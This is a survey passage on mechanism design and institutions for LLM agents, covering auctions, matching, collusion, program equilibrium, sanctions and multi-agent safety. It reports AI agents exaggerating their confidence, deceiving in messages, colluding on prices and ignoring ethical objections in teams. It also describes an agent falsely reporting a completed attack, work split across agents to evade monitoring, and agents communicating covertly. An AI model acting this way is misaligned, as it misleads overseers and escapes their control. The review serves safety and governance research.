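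These guarantees need strong assumptions. Training must be able to adjust each feature independently, which seems unlikely for features such as caution and helpfulness. The median must also approach the mean as labellers are added, which won't happen if a small minority cares intensely about something and everyone else is indifferent.

The risk of strategic lying also depends on who the labellers are. A contractor paid per comparison may have little interest in the final model, so carelessness is probably a bigger problem than lying. Lying is a more serious concern when an organisation or political group knows its answers will shape a widely used model.

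### Charging for influence

Payments can prevent the loss of welfare. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share the cost of fine-tuning a model. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The provider then maximises the groups' total value, minus a penalty for departing from the original model.

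Without payments, a group can usually gain by exaggerating. If it gives some value even to its least favourite answer, it can report a lower value for that answer and shift the model towards answers it likes more. Sun and colleagues prove that this works whatever the other groups report.

Their solution extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, which generalises the second-price auction. As with the Clarke tax, each group pays for the loss it causes the others. Suppose three hospitals choose between two models and drift doesn't matter:

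| | Value of model X | Value of model Y | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Hospital 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Hospital 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | |

The provider picks X. Without hospital 1, it would have picked Y, which is worth 5 to the others, while X is worth 1 to them. Hospital 1 therefore pays the difference, 4, and still gains 1. Hospital 2 could get Y by claiming to value it at 5, but it would then pay 4, the others' loss from switching to Y, for a model worth only 3 to it.

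The provider gets the model with the highest total value, and each group does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do. Sun and colleagues also show that small errors in the reported reward models create only a small incentive to lie. But the method assumes that each group can put a monetary value on a model and subtract its payment from that value. This is plausible for hospitals buying a service, but much less attractive for deciding how a public chatbot discusses abortion, because charging for influence would favour the rich. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because payments are often impractical.

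### Do language-model agents report honestly?

People often fail to report honestly even when doing so is their best strategy. Researchers have begun to test whether language models do better, and the most detailed evidence comes from matching and auctions.

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had GPT-5.2 (with reasoning mode off) and Gemini 2.5 Flash act as applicants in markets with five applicants and five places. They ran each combination of mechanism, model, preferences and wording 100 times. They also told every agent everyone's preferences, which makes profitable lies easiest to find.

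In deferred acceptance, applicants apply to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps its best applicant and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. A school can still replace a provisional applicant with a better one, so applicants never lose a place further down their list by trying for a school they prefer first. An adjusted version removes some priority claims to give applicants better places, but is no longer strategyproof. In random serial dictatorship, applicants choose in a random order.

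| Mechanism | Strategyproof for applicants | Honest reports by models | Honest reports by people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The first two rows cover the two sets of preferences under which lying could help in the adjusted version. The comparison in the last row is rougher because the instructions differed. Hoshino and colleagues also tested the Boston mechanism, where acceptances are final immediately, so an applicant rejected by their first choice may find their second already full. The models often lied about their preferences under this mechanism, and lying usually got them a better result.

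The results didn't fully match the theory. Top trading cycles, in which applicants in effect swap their priorities, is strategyproof, but Gemini's honesty rate under it was usually only 70–90%, lower than under the adjusted mechanism. Honesty was also about 4 percentage points lower when the prompt described a job market instead of school admissions, although the rules were the same.

In auctions, the wording of the rules can matter even more. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran second-price auctions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49, using four older models chosen because they still make mistakes. All four bid too little, by an average of $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, $1.60 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, $3.30 for GPT-4o and $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B. The most common plan was to bid just below the true value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners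 pay their own bids.

An ascending auction, in which the price rises and bidders decide whether to stay in, cut the average shortfall to between $0.10 and $1.20. It lets bidders see that honesty is safe without working out what the others might do. Telling the models that their bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, cut the average size of their errors from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking them to think about their opponents' bids made the errors larger.

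Newer models were almost perfectly honest under the standard wording, with an average error of $0.03 across GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Zhu and colleagues described the same payment rule as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70. In many cases it had correctly derived the two-thirds formula, but for an auction in which winners pay their own bids. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected by the change in wording.

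A smaller test in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) shows that checking who wins an auction isn't enough to tell whether bidders report their values honestly. In 30 auctions per model, the bidder with the highest value always won. That bidder bid its exact value every time with Llama 4 Scout, but only once with Llama 3.1 8B.

There is much less evidence about voting. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues built a benchmark of 600 small elections, half of them manipulable, but have not yet tested any language model on it. Random ballots exploit 22% of the manipulable elections, so a model would have to beat that to show any strategic skill. The earlier *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) found that the voting method and the order of the options changed the votes of GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, but it studied how closely models match human voters, not strategy.

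Incentives can also distort what agents report about their own work. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of six agents, built on two Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and used the contributions of the two most confident agents in each team. When a prompt rewarded agents for being selected, they raised their stated confidence by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

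Zhou and colleagues then added a standard penalty for inaccurate confidence, which reduced the increase to 0.07. But 52% of the agents that could cross the cutoff by exaggerating still did so. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so at a weight of 1, overstating by 0.1 adds a penalty of only 0.01, while crossing the cutoff brings the whole reward. Their mechanism cancels the reward for selection, charges a VCG-style payment and checks a random sample of contributions. When agents could also look up the expected payoff of each possible report, only 0.8% crossed the cutoff, compared with 75% under the penalty alone. The mechanism's guarantee requires the platform to know exactly how much agents benefit from selection.

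### Honest agents and aligned agents

An incentive-compatible mechanism makes honesty the best way for an agent to pursue its goals, but it doesn't make those goals good. For example, a second-price auction works as designed when it sells laboratory equipment to an agent that bids honestly and values the equipment most, even if that agent wants it to make a pathogen.

The guarantee also covers only the choices the designer modeled. The proof doesn't account for an agent that can break into the auctioneer's computer, for example. Payments, in turn, influence only agents that care about them. In these experiments the prompts supplied the goals and the payoffs, so the results show how well models pursue assigned goals but give little evidence of what a model would do with goals it had acquired in training.

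Even when agents' goals are assigned, the theory requires them to have stable preferences. The effect of the job-market wording is a fairly mild warning that they may not, and it could instead reflect a different reading of the rules. A bigger worry is dishonesty that incentives don't explain. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, including Conitzer) put GPT-5.4 agents in a simulation where they gathered resources and could talk freely. Agents whose goals were fully aligned with one another deceived in 29% of messages, compared with 22% for agents with competing goals. Removing the reward for lying may therefore not be enough to make such agents honest.

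Agents must also understand the rules, and good behaviour in a famous mechanism is weak evidence that they do. Hoshino and colleagues saw models name mechanisms and their best strategies unprompted, so the models may have been recalling textbooks. *Social Choice Quiz Results* (Peters, February 2026) gave models 25 questions about voting theory in a single prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 20 correctly, but GPT-5.2 answered only 12, even with extended thinking. Newer models would probably do better, but Sonnet 5's failure is still a reason to test agents on unfamiliar descriptions of a mechanism before relying on it.

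The last premise is that agents don't collude. Strategyproofness prevents an agent from gaining by misreporting alone, but a group can still gain by misreporting together. In the painting auction, the bidder with value 7 could agree with the winner to bid 0. The price would fall from 7 to 4, and the two could share the 3 saved.

Language models may not need an agreement to raise prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without communicating or being told to coordinate.

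According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), small changes in the prompt's wording affected how much the agents colluded, and their written plans showed concern about avoiding price wars. *Position* (2026) reports tacit collusion in a similar pricing game over 300 rounds, although its agents initially believed that prices should be near the competitive level. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was enough to produce this collusion.

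## Rules and institutions for AI agents

A second-price auction sets the rules for one sale, while an auction house is an institution that runs many sales under lasting rules, gives people the roles of seller, bidder and auctioneer, checks that winners pay, and bans those who don't. Agents that deal with each other for months will probably need similar institutions, because they have time to break promises or find loopholes.

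### Negotiation rules agreed in advance

Early research concentrated on the rules themselves. Rosenschein and Zlotkin, in *Consenting Agents*, a 1993 lecture on the ideas in their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994), imagined designers from IBM, Apple, Toshiba and Sony meeting to agree on how their scheduling programs will negotiate. The designers might want the rules to have five properties:

- Efficiency: no other agreement would benefit one agent without harming another.
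- Stability: no agent gains by changing its strategy.
- Simplicity: negotiating takes little computation and communication.
- Distribution: the system needs no central decision-maker.
- Symmetry: no agent has a special role.

In one example, two postmen share an 8-mile circular road that starts and ends at the post office. Postman 1 has a letter for a house 1 mile away and a letter for a house 3 miles away in the opposite direction. Postman 2 has a letter for the halfway point. If each delivered only his own letters, each would travel 8 miles. If both declare their letters, they toss a coin and the loser delivers everything, so each travels 4 miles on average.

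Postman 1 can do better by hiding the letter for the nearer house. Delivering only the other letter would take 6 miles, so postman 1 can refuse any deal that involves travelling 8. Postman 2 then agrees to deliver both declared letters, which adds no distance to postman 2's trip, and postman 1 secretly delivers the hidden one in 2 miles.

The designers can remove this incentive by having one postman, chosen by the toss of a weighted coin, deliver every declared letter. The weights maximise the product of the two postmen's expected savings. If postman 1 hides the letter and has a chance *p* of delivering the rest, the apparent savings are 6 − 8*p* and 8*p*, and their product is highest at *p* = 3/8. Postman 1 then travels 8 miles with probability 3/8 and 2 miles otherwise, an average of 4.25 miles, which is worse than the 4 miles from declaring the letter.

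Under these all-or-nothing deals, a postman on some road networks can still gain by inventing a letter, which he can quickly write if the other postman has to deliver it. Rosenschein and Zlotkin prove that no such lie benefits the liar if costs are concave, meaning that a new task never adds more cost to a large workload than to a smaller one contained in it. Database queries meet this condition, but delivery routes often don't, because a stop that is on the way in a short round can require a detour in a longer one.

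The agents in the book ignore future negotiations during the current one, according to a set of notes on it, *Protocols for Negotiation in literature*. This rules out reputation and retaliation, which are central to most lasting institutions.

### Social laws and norms

In the 1990s, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a stricter approach called social laws, which are set before the system starts running and forbid certain actions in certain situations. For example, a social law could make all warehouse robots drive east in odd aisles and west in even ones, which would prevent head-on collisions without negotiation. A useful law keeps agents out of each other's way but still lets each reach its goals, and finding one is NP-hard in general.

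Social laws work only if agents obey them. Much of the research in AAMAS's COINE area is instead about norms, which agents can break. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) contrasts norms with physical limits. A robot can't drive through a wall, but it can drive the wrong way down an aisle, though it may face a sanction for doing so. Breaking a norm is sometimes useful, for example if the robot has to reverse to avoid hitting someone.

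Electronic institutions implement norms in software. As Donnat explains in *Governing AI Economic Agency*, agents move between scenes, such as registration and bidding, and can enter a scene only if they hold the right role. The software enforces these rules regardless of how the agents work internally.

Even arbitrary norms may help artificial agents cooperate. *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026) cites an experiment by Köster and colleagues in which such norms improved cooperation.

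### Programs that read each other's code

People can't prove their intentions to each other, but programs can show each other their code. This matters in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player chooses between cooperating and defecting:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player choosing the row. As in the game between the two network companies, both players defect and each gets 1.

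Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other program before choosing. Tennenholtz called an equilibrium of this larger game a program equilibrium. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, credit McAfee with a simple program that sustains cooperation:

1. If the other program's code is identical to this program's code, cooperate.
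2. Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

This program is fragile, because one extra space in the other program's code leads to defection. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust version that cooperates with a small probability, such as 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. A program that always defects would earn only 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average against it. The 5% chance also ensures that two such programs eventually stop simulating each other.

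Transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither player can get a payoff above 1 by submitting a different program.

### Safe Pareto improvements

At AAMAS 2021, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied games that people or organisations (the principals) delegate to agents, when the principals can't assign probabilities to how the agents will play. They looked for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the agents' instructions that leave every principal at least as well off as in the original game, however the agents would have played it.

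Suppose two countries might fight over territory worth 10 to each. War would reduce each country's payoff by 3, and country A would win with probability 60%. On average, war is worth 3 to A and 1 to B. If their agents replace any war with a lottery for the territory that A wins 60% of the time, these values rise to 6 and 4. If the agents would have reached a peaceful deal anyway, nothing changes.

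The guarantee assumes that the new instructions don't change how the agents bargain. An agent that knew war had become harmless might threaten it more readily.

In their AAMAS 2025 paper, DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether self-interested principals with beliefs about each other would choose such improvements. In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to principal 1 and 1 to principal 2, slot 2 is worth 1 to principal 1 and 3 to principal 2, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both principals get 0.

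Each principal can add a renegotiation step to its program. If the programs would otherwise reach an inefficient outcome, each announces a set of better outcomes that it would accept, and they choose one from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this can guarantee each principal at least the lowest payoff it would get across all efficient outcomes, without lowering its expected payoff. In this example that payoff is 1, so the assistants can fall back on slot 3.

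A principal might worry that willingness to compromise would weaken its bargaining position. The proof addresses this by adding only outcomes that raise the other side to exactly its guaranteed minimum, so the other side has no reason to hold out for more. But the proof assumes that principals are certain nobody will punish them for renegotiating, and that they choose to renegotiate when doing so doesn't change their expected payoff. The programs must also be able to read each other's code exactly.

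The theorem's guarantee is limited, because it doesn't ensure that the principals will agree to toss a coin between slots 1 and 2, which would give each of them 2 on average.

### Paying to simulate another agent

Reading the code of a neural network usually reveals little about what it will do, but someone can run a copy and watch. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024; also at AAMAS 2025) studies when this helps. In the paper's example, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. Alice and Bob each gain $20,000 if the robot cooperates, but Bob steals the $100,000 if it defects. Bob would do better by defecting, so Alice refuses to lend.

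If Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot and learn exactly what it will do, there is an equilibrium in which Bob submits a defecting robot only 2% of the time. Alice simulates the robot 80% of the time and otherwise lends without checking. On average, Alice gains $17,600 and Bob gains $20,000. Some cheating remains because Alice would stop paying to simulate the robot if Bob never cheated.

This equilibrium disappears if the robot makes random choices that Alice can't predict, so that simulation reveals only its probability of cooperating. Bob can then lower that probability to 83.3%, at which Alice only breaks even by lending. She can't recover the $2,000, so she has no reason to simulate and refuses to lend.

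Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust Bob partially, for example through a safer bank. With partial trust, she gains $10,000 if the robot cooperates and loses $25,000 if it defects. If the robot's probability of cooperating falls below about 88%, Alice prefers partial trust, which is worse for Bob, so he mostly submits a robot that cooperates 88% of the time. In the resulting equilibrium, Alice gains about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200.

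Such improvements depend heavily on the game. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this weaker form of simulation can't make both players better off when the simulated agent sees the other player's move before choosing its own. Deciding whether it helps in an arbitrary game is NP-hard. They also assume that simulation is accurate, which might not hold for a language model that detects when it is being simulated and behaves better as a result.

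### Cooperation among language models

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether language models develop cooperative norms without a designer. Twelve copies of a model each started with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, half of the agents chose how much to give to a partner, who received double that amount. No pair met twice, so an agent could gain from its generosity only through reputation. After the last round, the six agents with the most resources survived, and six new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

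Over ten generations, societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did much better than those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than those of GPT-4o. When agents could spend resources to punish others, only the Claude societies benefited. Results also varied between runs of the same model. These models are now old, but the experiment still suggests that a rule that works for one model may not work for another.

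In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) had language models write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They found that models differed in how well their aggressive and cooperative strategies fared.

Such experiments often adapt studies of people. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) argues that researchers still lack a sound method for adapting these studies, so the experiments' results may depend on details of the set-up.

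More recently, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment on agents that share a goal. It compared single agents with teams whose members had different roles and communicated with each other. Ten tasks asked for business proposals in situations based on US enforcement cases. One of these was to raise a bank's profits, based on a case in which a lender had discriminated illegally. The other two were software tasks, one on recommending news when misinformation attracts more views, and one on choosing which patients to treat for sepsis when treatment costs eight times as much as discharge.

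With Claude Opus 4.1, teams were better at achieving business goals but behaved less ethically. People who rated 74 of the business proposals without knowing their origin gave single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for teams. Single agents refused more often, but refusals accounted for only 22% of the gap in the automated ethics scores. The gap was much smaller with Opus 4.5 in two of the three settings:

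| Setting | Teams' ethics score minus single agents', Opus 4.1 | The same difference, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| News recommendation | −0.14 | −0.14 |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini mostly showed no such gap, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the sizes of the gaps may be out of date.

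The transcripts suggest why teams did worse. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and agents often ignored ethical concerns that their instructions didn't mention. When some agents objected, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Reviewers approved work that conflicted with their own. Shen and colleagues tried 90 team designs with different sizes, roles and hierarchies, but the gap didn't depend strongly on the design, and simple review steps didn't close it.

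### Safe systems with unsafe agents

*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, an AAMAS paper by Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), takes its approach from the management of human error. After an accident, an organisation can retrain the person who made the mistake. It can also assume that people will keep making mistakes and redesign the system so that those mistakes do less harm. Alignment researchers have mostly retrained the model, and Bellay and colleagues want designers to work on the surrounding system as well.

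One proposal is to give data-heavy tasks to separate agents, so that the main agent doesn't lose track of its safety instructions. A restricted language for requests would let other software check the actions an agent requests. Critic agents could look for steps that are harmless alone but harmful together. For example, an armed vehicle might have permission to "look" and to "shoot", but using the two together could break a ban on targeting civilians.

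The paper doesn't test these proposals. The comparison with human error also works better for mistakes than for bad goals, because a misaligned agent might search for gaps in the safety checks, which a pilot who misreads a dial isn't doing.

Ortega (2026), in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, suggests dividing capabilities among different agents, which can reduce risk when causing harm requires several capabilities. This makes sense when the agents can't easily combine their capabilities, but dividing tasks can also hide what the tasks are for, so someone still has to watch the whole system. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a cyber-espionage campaign in which attackers split harmful tasks across agents and Anthropic's monitoring failed.

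Donnat's paper from the 2026 COINE workshop is about what agents can access in the human economy. It describes eight functions in which an agent may be more or less independent, including planning, execution and learning. It identifies six "gates" that institutions could open or close: legal status, finance, digital services, physical infrastructure, scarce resources such as computing power, and the labour market.

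The risk from an AI agent depends on the combination of its independence and its access to resources. An agent that plans independently can do only limited damage if it can't earn money or buy computing power. If it can do both, it could use its earnings to run more copies of itself. Donnat therefore proposes making access depend on verified properties of the agent. But companies gain by giving their agents more independence, and institutions face pressure to grant access. Many separate decisions could add up to a dangerous combination of independence and access that nobody chose.

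Rules are also easier to maintain if the members agree with them. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) defines a value–norm equilibrium as a state in which a system's norms align with its members' values. If most passengers ignore a strict mask rule, for example, the organisation can revise the rule or the passengers can reconsider their values. A value–norm equilibrium differs from a Nash equilibrium because a member might still gain by breaking a norm.

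Ajmeri and colleagues presented this as a research agenda at AAMAS 2026. They point out that no existing measure can distinguish members who accept a norm from those who comply only for fear of sanctions. This is a serious gap for AI safety, because the two groups may behave identically until monitoring fails. Their model assumes that agents represent the values of their principals, so it is less useful for agents that have acquired harmful goals.

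### When sanctions work

If an agent cares only about its expected payoff, a penalty deters it when the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting against a cooperator gains 2, so the fine must be above 4 if monitors detect half of all defections and above 100 if they detect one in fifty.

Rule violations may be hard to detect even when agents keep records. Bellay and colleagues describe an agent that completes only the first and last steps of a five-step cyberattack but reports completing all five. Monitoring by other agents helps only if those agents are reliable, and they might file false reports to get their rivals punished.

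Sanctions, like payments, influence only agents that care about them. *Emergence of Secondary Norm from Distributed Interaction of Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes simulated agents that vote on the fine for breaking a rule against collisions. The agents settle on a stable fine without a central authority, but their designers chose what motivates them. A ban has little effect on a real AI agent that stops running after its current task or can return under another name.

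Punishing the principal is more promising. Ajmeri and colleagues make principals accountable for their agents. A company that expects to be punished for its agent's breaches has a reason to choose and supervise the agent carefully. This works only to the extent that the company can control the agent.

Finally, an institution can't govern dealings outside it. METR (August 2026), in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", found that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Hidden communication also undermines program equilibrium, because an agent's code reveals less about its behaviour if the agent can receive new instructions later. Designers therefore need ordinary computer security, such as limits on network access, to keep agents within the institution's rules.
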